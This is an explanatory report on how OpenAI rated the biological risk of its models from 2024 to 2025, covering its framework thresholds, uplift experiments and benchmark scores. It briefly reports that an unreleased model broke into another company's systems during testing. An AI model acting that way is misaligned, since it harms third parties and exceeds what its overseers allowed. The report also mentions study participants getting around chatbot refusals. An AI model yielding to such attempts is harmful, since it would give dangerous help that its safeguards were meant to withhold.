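# OpenAI's assessment of biological risk, from "mild uplift" (2024) to High capability (2025)

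## OpenAI's risk levels and what "High" means

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests whether its AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. In January 2024, it reported that its model GPT-4 gave people at most a "mild uplift" in planning a biological threat. Uplift means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach the level of biological capability it calls High. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web by itself, as the first model at that level. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

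High is a rating in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding what each rating requires. OpenAI wrote the levels itself and can change them. It released a beta version on 18 December 2023, a month before the "mild uplift" finding, and version 2 on 15 April 2025, which applied to both 2025 announcements. Some of the difference between "mild uplift" and High could therefore come from changes in how the framework defines its levels.

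### Who rates a model and who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a dedicated Preparedness team ran the tests, kept a scorecard of risk levels, and sent a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board and a new Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel with expertise from across the company. The SAG weighed each case, and its chair passed it to leadership with a draft of possible next steps. Leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designated, made the final decision, which the board could reverse.

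The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps this chain and adds two reports. The SAG now reads a Capabilities Report with the test results and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more research. If the model has crossed one, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report on the measures that keep users from getting dangerous help, and recommends whether to deploy the model.

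The SAG's advice does not bind anyone. Both versions state that leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. The beta required it to consult the board on those appointments, but version 2 does not. Below the board, OpenAI judges its own models, and outside checks on that judgement became more conditional in version 2. In the beta, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations at intervals set by the SAG. In version 2, it promises outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only if it judges that a deployment warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible".

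There is some dispute over who does the testing now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, and later added OpenAI's denial. Nobody disputes that different senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons, both related to hacking: an upcoming model that might have reached the top level for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model that broke into another company's systems during testing.

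### The biological levels in both versions

The beta had four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as a group. Version 2 has two levels, for biological and chemical threats only.

| Level | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Information "with comparable utility to existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)" | No such level |
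| Medium | "Meaningfully improved assistance" that helps "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields" create a known threat | No such level |
| High | Enables an expert to develop "a novel threat vector", or enables "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" |
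| Critical | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or enables "anyone" to create a known threat, or completes the whole process with tools and no human intervention | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole process with tools and no human intervention |

The beta distinguishes Medium from High mainly by whom the model helps. A model is Medium if it helps a trained specialist make a known threat, and High if it helps a novice do so. A novice here has basic relevant training but no specialist experience. The beta's example is someone who has taken an introductory undergraduate biology course, and version 2 uses the phrase "a basic relevant technical background". Someone with no scientific training is not a novice in this sense.

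OpenAI's reasoning depends on how many people could do harm. In the beta, OpenAI argued that the risk at Medium is limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". A specialist who gets help from a model could do much of the work without it. Letting people with basic training create biological threats would, according to OpenAI, be "a major increase in accessibility, which requires drastic action".

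Specialists differ from novices largely in their tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually learn by doing. A student can look up a published procedure but may not notice that it is going wrong, or know what to change when it does. The beta lists tacit knowledge among the kinds of help to experts that would make a model Medium. Novices have a wider gap to close because they lack years of experience in a wet lab, a laboratory where people do physical biological work. A model could explain the theory perfectly and still leave a novice unable to carry out the work, so tests of factual knowledge alone cannot settle whether a model is High.

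Version 2 kept the novice criterion but dropped two other clauses. In the beta, a model was also High if it let an expert develop a new threat, even a weak one, since OpenAI regarded that as "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". Version 2 counts only highly dangerous new threats, and a model that lets an expert develop one is Critical. The beta also rated a model Critical if it enabled "anyone", trained or not, to create a known threat. Under version 2 such a model would be only High, since a model that can guide an untrained person can presumably also guide a novice.

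The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, which discussed the beta, welcomed the idea of tying safety measures to test results in advance and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version. Deleting the clauses instead raised the thresholds for biology.

OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because, in its words, they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work, meaning that neither level stopped a release. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concedes that one could argue this, but defends the lower levels as a scale that helped people think about how capable different models were. The objection has some force, because a rating below High does not show whether a model fell far short or barely missed. For o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under version 2, the system card (OpenAI's report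 on a model's safety tests and safeguards) states that they "do not reach the High threshold", but readers have to check the individual test results to see how close they came.

### What each version lets OpenAI release

Under the beta, OpenAI was to score every model twice with the same evaluations, before and after adding safeguards, which it called "mitigations". It could deploy only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported the same rule when the beta came out. If a model scored High before safeguards, OpenAI had to hold it back until the safeguards brought the score down to Medium. OpenAI noted that releasing the model only to trusted parties might count as an effective safeguard.

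Version 2 drops the second score. A model's level now describes what it can do without safeguards, so a High model is still High when OpenAI releases it. OpenAI has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI called its earlier method of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed" and replaced it with separate assessments of each safeguard.

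OpenAI first lists the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm, then matches safeguards to each, and decides how to measure whether each safeguard works and how well it has to work. To show that the risk from malicious users is contained, it can argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will catch people who get past the refusals before they do harm on an unacceptable scale, or that only people it has reason to trust get access. A model rated High must also meet security requirements, meant to stop outsiders or insiders from stealing it, while it is still in development.

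OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize". The beta's rule was tied to a defined level, although OpenAI admitted at the time that the levels were "speculative". In version 2, the SAG judges whether the remaining risk is small enough, and leadership accepts or rejects that judgment. The new method is probably better for examining safeguards, because a capability test on a model that refuses to answer mostly measures the refusals, but it also gives OpenAI more discretion over what counts as sufficient.

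OpenAI may loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

At the Critical level, the limits also apply to development. Under the beta, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if its score after safeguards was High or below. Under version 2, OpenAI must stop developing a biologically Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that version 2 did not specify them. OpenAI has since designated one model Critical, Astra in September 2026, but its *Path to Astra* says this rating is for cybersecurity.

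### The baseline: better than what?

The two versions use different comparisons for "meaningful assistance". The beta compares a model with "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines, and names no year. Version 2 compares it with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's criteria for which risks to track use the same cut-off. A risk has to be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021") and without advanced AI.

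Suppose novices get 20 percent of a planning task right with the tools of 2021, 35 percent with an AI model already on the market, and 40 percent with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over the model people can already use. A company that counts earlier AI models among "existing resources" could therefore release a series of slightly better models without any of them appearing to give meaningful assistance. With a fixed baseline, those small gains add up. Other things being equal, version 2 therefore makes it easier for a model to count as High, and harder for a later, stronger model to fall below the threshold just because its competitors have caught up.

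The practical effect of this change is less certain, because the beta's examples of existing resources do not include AI models, so a strict reader could have arrived at something close to the 2021 baseline anyway. The fixed year also complicates experiments. If researchers give a comparison group today's internet, the group has more than the tools of 2021, since search engines may now show AI-written answers. If those extras help, the experiment understates the assistance relative to version 2's baseline.

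OpenAI rates a model's capability against a 2021 baseline but later weighs the risk of releasing it against present-day conditions. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that already exists from other companies' High or Critical models.

### Uplift is a measurement, a level is a judgement

To measure uplift, researchers give one group of people the model and another only the ordinary resources, then compare their average scores. The difference is the uplift, with some uncertainty because the groups also differ by chance. The beta sketches such tests under the name "GPT vs search". In one, undergraduates with some biology coursework do a written planning task, some with a search engine alone and some with a search engine and GPT. In another, professionals with training beyond a doctorate do the same. OpenAI included only placeholders for the results,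 but the design closely matches the definitions because it tests novices and experts separately and compares access to the model with search alone.

Version 2 bases risk levels on a wider mix of evidence. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure "proxies" for the dangerous capability. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. If the SAG wants more evidence, it can order "deep dives", which include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, consultations with specialists, and wet lab studies by third parties. The finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The procedure doesn't require a comparison between groups of people.

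These tests are also better at ruling a level out than at establishing it. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to get a novice through them, but a model that answers all of them might still not give a novice enough help to succeed in the lab. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet Californian and European law, acknowledges this. It keeps the novice definition and the 2021 baseline, and records that OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold when OpenAI was "unable to rule out" that the model had reached it, even without direct evidence. The designation is precautionary, in that OpenAI applies the safeguards that High requires without having shown that the model is High.

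Nobody can test the definition directly, because that would require asking novices to create a real biological threat. Even good experiments with human participants measure performance on a proxy, such as a written plan or harmless laboratory work, and someone still has to judge how much uplift on the proxy would be "meaningful". OpenAI measured the "mild uplift" of January 2024 on one such proxy. The Framework allowed it to make the High designation of July 2025 as a judgement, without repeating that measurement.

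## Experiments with human participants

### The January 2024 study of GPT-4

The "mild uplift" finding comes from OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports an experiment with 100 people. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Fifty were biology experts with PhDs and professional wet lab experience. The other fifty, whom OpenAI called students, had taken at least one university course in biology, so they roughly matched the framework's idea of a novice. OpenAI randomly split each group in half. One half could use only the internet, and the other could also use GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. OpenAI would disqualify anyone in the internet-only groups who used an AI tool, including AI answers in search engines.

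Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one task for each of five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent, so participants could not combine their answers into a single plan. Participants worked entirely in writing. They had up to five hours and typically took about three.

OpenAI used five measures. Expert graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored answers out of 10 for accuracy (including the key steps), completeness (including the details needed to carry out those steps, such as tacit knowledge) and innovation (finding new approaches). OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

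The experts used a helpful-only GPT-4, a version that does not refuse requests. The students used the standard model, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. An automated text search found refusals in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the experts'. If GPT-4 helped experts more than students, the reason could be the experts' knowledge or the version they used.

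With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, although OpenAI noted that models tend to write long answers, while people searching the web do not always write down everything they find. GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, speed or perceived difficulty. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of at least 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

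### The dispute over statistical significance

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between two groups at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call the difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 5 percent.

OpenAI ran 50 significance tests, one for each combination of measure, task and level of expertise. With a 5 percent threshold, two or three of them would be expected to come out significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each p-value had to be below 0.1 percent. None of the differences met the corrected threshold.

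In a footnote, OpenAI added that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct for multiple comparisons, the difference would have been statistically significant. The footnote gives no p-value.

News coverage was mildly reassuring. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) called the result "good news, sort of". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, argued in February 2024 that the footnote undermined this reading. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test.

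Marcus is right about the main question. The correction makes sense for finding out which tasks GPT-4 helped with, but a company that wants to know whether its model helps at all should not need each task to pass a much stricter test. Choosing total accuracy after seeing the results is still risky, since a researcher can look for whichever measure gives a significant difference. Marcus himself called for a larger study of experts with a single test registered in advance.

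Some of his other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to getting tails on five coin flips in a row, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain more capable experts, it would tend to do better on every task. He also noted that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern on the formulation task, against 1 of 25 without it. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 17 percent of the time.

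Marcus was mainly worried about GPT-4 helping experts, and thought the results gave less cause for concern about non-experts. Under the beta framework then in force, help for experts pointed to a Medium rating, so even if he read the statistics correctly, GPT-4 could still be well below High.

### What a study of this size could miss

Even without the correction, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 25 people in each group, a single uncorrected test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power) only if the effect is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. At the threshold for 50 tests, the effect would have to exceed 1.1 standard deviations for the same power, so a model could help substantially without producing a significant result.

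OpenAI acknowledged this, writing that the sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". It also noted that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, whereas in tests for dangerous capabilities false negatives may do far more harm. A false positive leads a company to take unnecessary precautions, but a false negative could lead it to release a dangerous model without the precautions it needs. OpenAI nevertheless chose a correction that makes false negatives more likely, which is odd. Its conclusion was more careful than its test, though, because it said that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats" rather than that the model had no effect.

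OpenAI listed other limitations that could have masked uplift. GPT-4 had no browsing or data analysis tools, and participants worked alone. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general. OpenAI also did not know how large a gain would be dangerous, and could not have learned this from a larger sample.

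Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticized the scoring because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This is realistic in that a failed early step would stop the whole process, but it hides partial help. Walsh thought even "mild uplift" might be an overstatement, because the study measured access to information and not the ability to create a threat. He also said that it used only one threat scenario, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of five tasks about five different agents.

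Walsh compared the study with *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which the research organisation RAND had published the same month. In RAND's study, teams played attackers. By Walsh's account, 15 teams of three were spread over four scenarios, and each wrote a full plan. All had the internet, and some also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Expert judges found no significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot, and considered none of them likely to succeed. Partway through, RAND added a team that was very experienced with language models, because others were struggling to get past the chatbots' refusals. That team scored nearly twice as high as the corresponding teams, and RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

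RAND's result does not contradict OpenAI's. RAND tested so few teams that it could also have missed a moderate effect, and its teams had to work around refusals that OpenAI's experts rarely met. A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), took a different view, arguing from examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

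### The July 2025 novice test

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a later comparison with novices, alongside the company's first High designation. Contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering fields other than biology took two one-hour quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about a different biological threat. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model, and the other with ChatGPT agent.

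On the first quiz, people without ChatGPT agent averaged 44.7 percent and people with it 50.5 percent. On the second, the averages were 37.8 percent without it and 36.9 percent with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect an effect it called large, a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

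OpenAI did not publish d for either quiz, but it can be estimated from the published figures. OpenAI gave 95 percent confidence intervals for the averages, which extend about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. On the first quiz, this gives standard deviations of about 13.5 points without the model and 27.9 with it, or 22.7 when pooled. Dividing the 5.8-point difference by 22.7 gives d of about 0.26. The same calculation for the second quiz gives about −0.03.

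| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference | Estimated d | p-value against d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Second | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points | −0.03 | 0.99 |

OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6, rather than whether there was any difference, which is the usual test. So a low p-value would have been evidence of a large effect, and a p-value near 1 is evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6. If the true effect on the first quiz were 0.6, only about 5 percent of experiments like this one would produce a difference as small as the one OpenAI found. On the second quiz, only about 1 percent would. An effect of 0.6 or more is therefore unlikely, although the result on the first quiz only just meets the usual 5 percent standard.

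The results are much less informative about smaller effects. If the true effect on the first quiz were 0.3, an observed effect of 0.26 would be unsurprising, and the same kind of test against 0.3 would give a p-value of about 0.58. An effect of 0.6 is a gain of roughly 14 percentage points on the first quiz and 16 on the second. The margin of error on the first quiz runs from a drop of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. The second quiz shows no sign of a benefit, but its margin of error includes gains of up to about 11 points.

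OpenAI first concluded that ChatGPT agent "did not have a large effect" in this setting, which the test supports. Later in the same document, it cited the test as showing that "novices were unable to gain significant uplift". The results do not justify the second claim if "significant" means large enough to matter, because a gain of 10 points on a quiz about weapons might matter.

The test also had a different purpose from the 2024 study. Participants used a version of the product with its safeguards on, and OpenAI reported the results as evidence about those safeguards. A novice could have learned little because the model lacked the relevant information or because it refused to answer. High capability refers to what a model can do without safeguards, so low scores in this test cannot show that ChatGPT agent fell short of it. The participants' backgrounds were outside biology, so they may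 also have had less relevant training than the novices in the framework's definition.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Neither of these experiments involved practical work, where tacit knowledge matters most. To fill this gap, OpenAI planned to work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, on a study of how scientists could use its models safely in the lab. It announced the partnership in July 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Los Alamos said that experts would carry out and troubleshoot a set of safe, standard procedures with help from GPT-4o, a model that can work with images and sound as well as text. Later that year, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that the work was under way.

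The apparent outcome, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025), came out in late 2025 and was much more modest. It tested ten novices, not the experts that Los Alamos had described. OpenAI provided access to its models, and Los Alamos paid for the research. Participants with AI did somewhat better on a harmless laboratory procedure, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with ten people only an enormous difference would have been. OpenAI published its own wet lab study in December 2025, but it tested whether a model could improve a laboratory procedure, not whether a model helped novices do better.

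The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial by an outside group. The trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. For eight weeks, from June to August 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on five harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. They received goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

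The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's models included o3, from the same family as ChatGPT agent, and later GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous content, so the trial came closer than OpenAI's July quizzes to testing capability. The researchers also blocked AI answers in search engines for the internet-only group, which brings the comparison closer to the 2021 baseline in version 2 of the framework.

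Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, which was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether AI helps. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and chose the size of the trial accordingly. With so few successes, they calculated that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

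Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI assistance. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates for this task were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across individual tasks, arguing that each was a separate skill. If they had applied the Bonferroni correction to the four tasks they tested separately, the threshold would have been 0.0125 and neither result would have been significant.

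After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to make better use of the data. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes the possibility that AI reduced success, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 percent. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A test that counts only finished work would miss this kind of help, as Walsh had warned about OpenAI's scoring.

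Records of participants' activity suggest why the benefit was modest. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part was seeing how to do something. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, so better-trained users might have got more out of the same models.

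The trial does not settle whether those models met the definition of High. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, and participants did not have to join the steps into one process. But a determined person might put in more than eight weeks of part-time work. The trial was also only partly independent of OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, was one of the funders, and OpenAI staff were among those who helped design the trial. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and an independent statistician assigned people to groups. OpenAI could not have used the results in its July 2025 decision because the trial was still running.

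More recent trials have found larger effects on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87), although they did worse than the models alone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a misuse test in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for causing a biological catastrophe. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone, and even the best plan was not fully workable. For laboratory work, the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still describes the evidence of uplift as mixed.

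## Benchmarks and expert tests, from GPT-4o to ChatGPT agent

Comparing groups of people takes months and often gives an uncertain answer. OpenAI relied mostly on two quicker methods to rate new models before release. It compared the models' scores on biology questions with those of human experts, and it asked specialists to use the models and judge them.

| Date | Model | Rating for biology | Main evidence |
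|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low | Experts and novices answered written questions with and without the model |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Medium | Experts often preferred its answers to those of other experts and found it useful for planning |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium | Higher scores on several tests, but experts doubted it would fully enable an average novice |
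| April 2025 | o3 | Below High | Test scores, with no explanation of why they fell short of High |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | A small improvement over models that OpenAI already considered close to High |

OpenAI released o3 under version 2 of the framework, which has no Medium level, so the o3 rating was not a step down from Medium. OpenAI has continued to treat new models as High in biology, most recently in its *GPT-5.6 August update* of 2026.

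### From Low to Medium

For GPT-4o, OpenAI again gave written tasks to people with and without the model. In a graph in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), novices score roughly 20 to 30 percent with the internet alone and 50 to 70 percent with GPT-4o. OpenAI still rated the risk Low, concluding that the model did not help enough with creating biological threats to reach Medium. A forum commentary, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, pointed out that OpenAI does not mention the clear benefit shown in the graph, and found it puzzling that novices scored about as well as experts. The Low rating is hard to reconcile with the graph, unless OpenAI assumed that better answers on written tasks would make little difference in practice.

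The rating rose a month later with o1-preview, an early version of o1, which reasons at length before answering. OpenAI concluded in its *o1 System Card*, first published in September 2024, that o1-preview met the definition of Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

The most informative test behind this conclusion compared the model's answers with those of human experts. OpenAI showed 44 biology experts pairs of answers to long questions about creating a threat, one from a model and one from a human expert who had used the internet. It chose the human answers from the three highest-scoring ones. These experts judged helpful-only o1-preview more accurate in 72 percent of comparisons, and its answers easier to carry out in a laboratory in 74 percent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 52 and 54 percent, about level with the human experts.

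OpenAI also gave six biologists a week with helpful-only o1-preview. All six said it helped significantly beyond what the internet offers and sped up their searches, but only two said it gave them valuable information they would not have found online. The biologists also found that it often invented citations. With six people and no comparison group, the test provides little evidence about the size of the uplift. The two tests together still make a reasonable case for Medium, since they concern help with the kind of planning an expert would do.

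### Could o1-preview help a novice?

OpenAI said o1-preview did not have High capability because creating a threat takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". This is a weak argument, because it would apply to any model that only produces text. The novice in the framework's definition already has basic training, and a model might help by coaching them through the laboratory work.

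OpenAI was still developing its laboratory study with Los Alamos, so it used three sets of multiple-choice questions as an early indication of laboratory skill. Critics argued in late 2024 that the results did not rule out meaningful help to novices, because a test can do that only if it is clearly easier than coaching a novice and the model clearly fails it.

- **ProtocolQA** has 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. A nearly finished o1-preview scored about 74 percent and the final version 81 percent. OpenAI gave no human score, but FutureHouse, the research organisation that created the questions, had reported about 79 percent for experts with internet access.
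- **The tacit knowledge test**, which OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, covers all five stages of creating a threat. The nearly finished model scored 67 to 69 percent, against 67 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI again gave no human score.
- **Cloning Scenarios** has 33 questions about planning experiments with DNA. The model scored 36 to 39 percent, well below the 60 percent or so that FutureHouse reported for experts. But those experts could use specialist software, and the questions may be harder than much of what a novice would need to know.

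The critics were right about the tests. o1-preview clearly fell short of experts only on the questions least relevant to coaching a novice, but this doesn't show that it had High capability.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied directly, but it filled some of the gaps in its next assessment, the *o1 System Card*, published on 5 December 2024. It made the ProtocolQA questions open-ended, which is harder because the model cannot pick from a list, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42 percent, and every model scored lower. These results were better evidence for a rating below High than anything OpenAI had published in September.

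In the new human scores for the tacit knowledge test, by contrast, the median expert got 57 percent, and every tested model, including o1-preview, did better. None of the models reached the expert consensus of 80 percent, presumably the score experts get when they pool their answers.

Specialists from Signature Science, an organisation that works on national security and the life sciences, also tried to get helpful-only o1 to help design new chemical and biological weapons. They rated 22 of their 34 scenarios Medium and the other 12 Low. OpenAI kept o1 at Medium and repeated its argument about laboratory skills.

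It is not entirely clear which version of o1 these scores describe. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that OpenAI had largely tested a different model from the one it released, and said the company had not substantively answered his questions within two days. The online edition of the card lists two versions, a nearly finished one and the one OpenAI released on 5 December. If most of the scores come from the unfinished version, they may understate the released model's capabilities.

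### "On the cusp" of High

OpenAI gave o3-mini, a smaller model, another Medium rating in January 2025. It first said that its models were close to High in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report, and it runs on an early version of o3. OpenAI rated it Medium but wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and that it expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future". In September and December, OpenAI had argued that models cannot replace laboratory skills, but its summary no longer included that argument.

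OpenAI did not say which tests it meant. Deep research scored up to 62 percent on a set of virology questions, compared with 59 percent for o1. It scored about 70 percent on the tacit knowledge test. On the open-ended protocol questions, the released version scored only 27 to 28 percent, far below the median scientist.

Results differed on BioLP-Bench, a similar published test about laboratory protocols, where deep research and o3-mini both beat the expert average of 38.4 percent. Those experts were graduate students, while the baseline for the other protocol test came from scientists with PhDs, which may explain part of the difference. Whether a model is "better than experts" at fixing procedures therefore depends heavily on which questions and which experts OpenAI uses.

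The clearest reason for staying at Medium came from a group of experts who tried deep research and looked at its results. They thought it would not "fully" enable the average novice to create a biological threat. Their judgment leaves open how much it would help a more capable novice, or one who needed help with only part of the process.

In April 2025, OpenAI repeated the "on the cusp" passage for o3, and its Safety Advisory Group decided that the model did not reach High capability. The company published scores from four sets of questions but no expert reviews of the model's biological abilities. It had given US and UK government AI institutes early access for biological testing, but reported no results from them in the biology section.

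The helpful-only version of o3 with web access scored 43 percent on the open-ended protocol questions, one point above the median scientist. OpenAI later lowered this score after removing more cases in which the model might have found answers online. Even the original one-point lead was well within the margin of error from the choice of questions alone, which is about 9 points in either direction for a score near 43 percent on 108 questions. OpenAI acknowledges that its published margins leave this out and reflect only how much a model's answers vary when it attempts the same questions again.

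Critics later objected that OpenAI had never explained why o3 was below High. They pointed to the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on which o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI does not appear to have answered this either. o3 did fall short of the expert consensus on tacit knowledge and, after the correction, of the median scientist on protocols. Those results would be a weak defence of the lower classification, because ChatGPT agent fell short of the same two scores three months later and OpenAI treated it as High.

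The objection therefore succeeds as a complaint about missing reasons, but it doesn't prove that o3 met the definition.

In June 2025, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High capability. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent the following month.

### ChatGPT agent against human experts

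OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent with web access on the same kinds of questions it had given o3. The results barely differed from those of earlier models.

| Test | Human scores | ChatGPT agent | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 multiple-choice questions) | Average 40% | Above the average, but no better than earlier models | All above the average |
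| Laboratory protocols (108 open-ended questions) | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% | Highest of the models, but below both | All below both |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two | All between the two |

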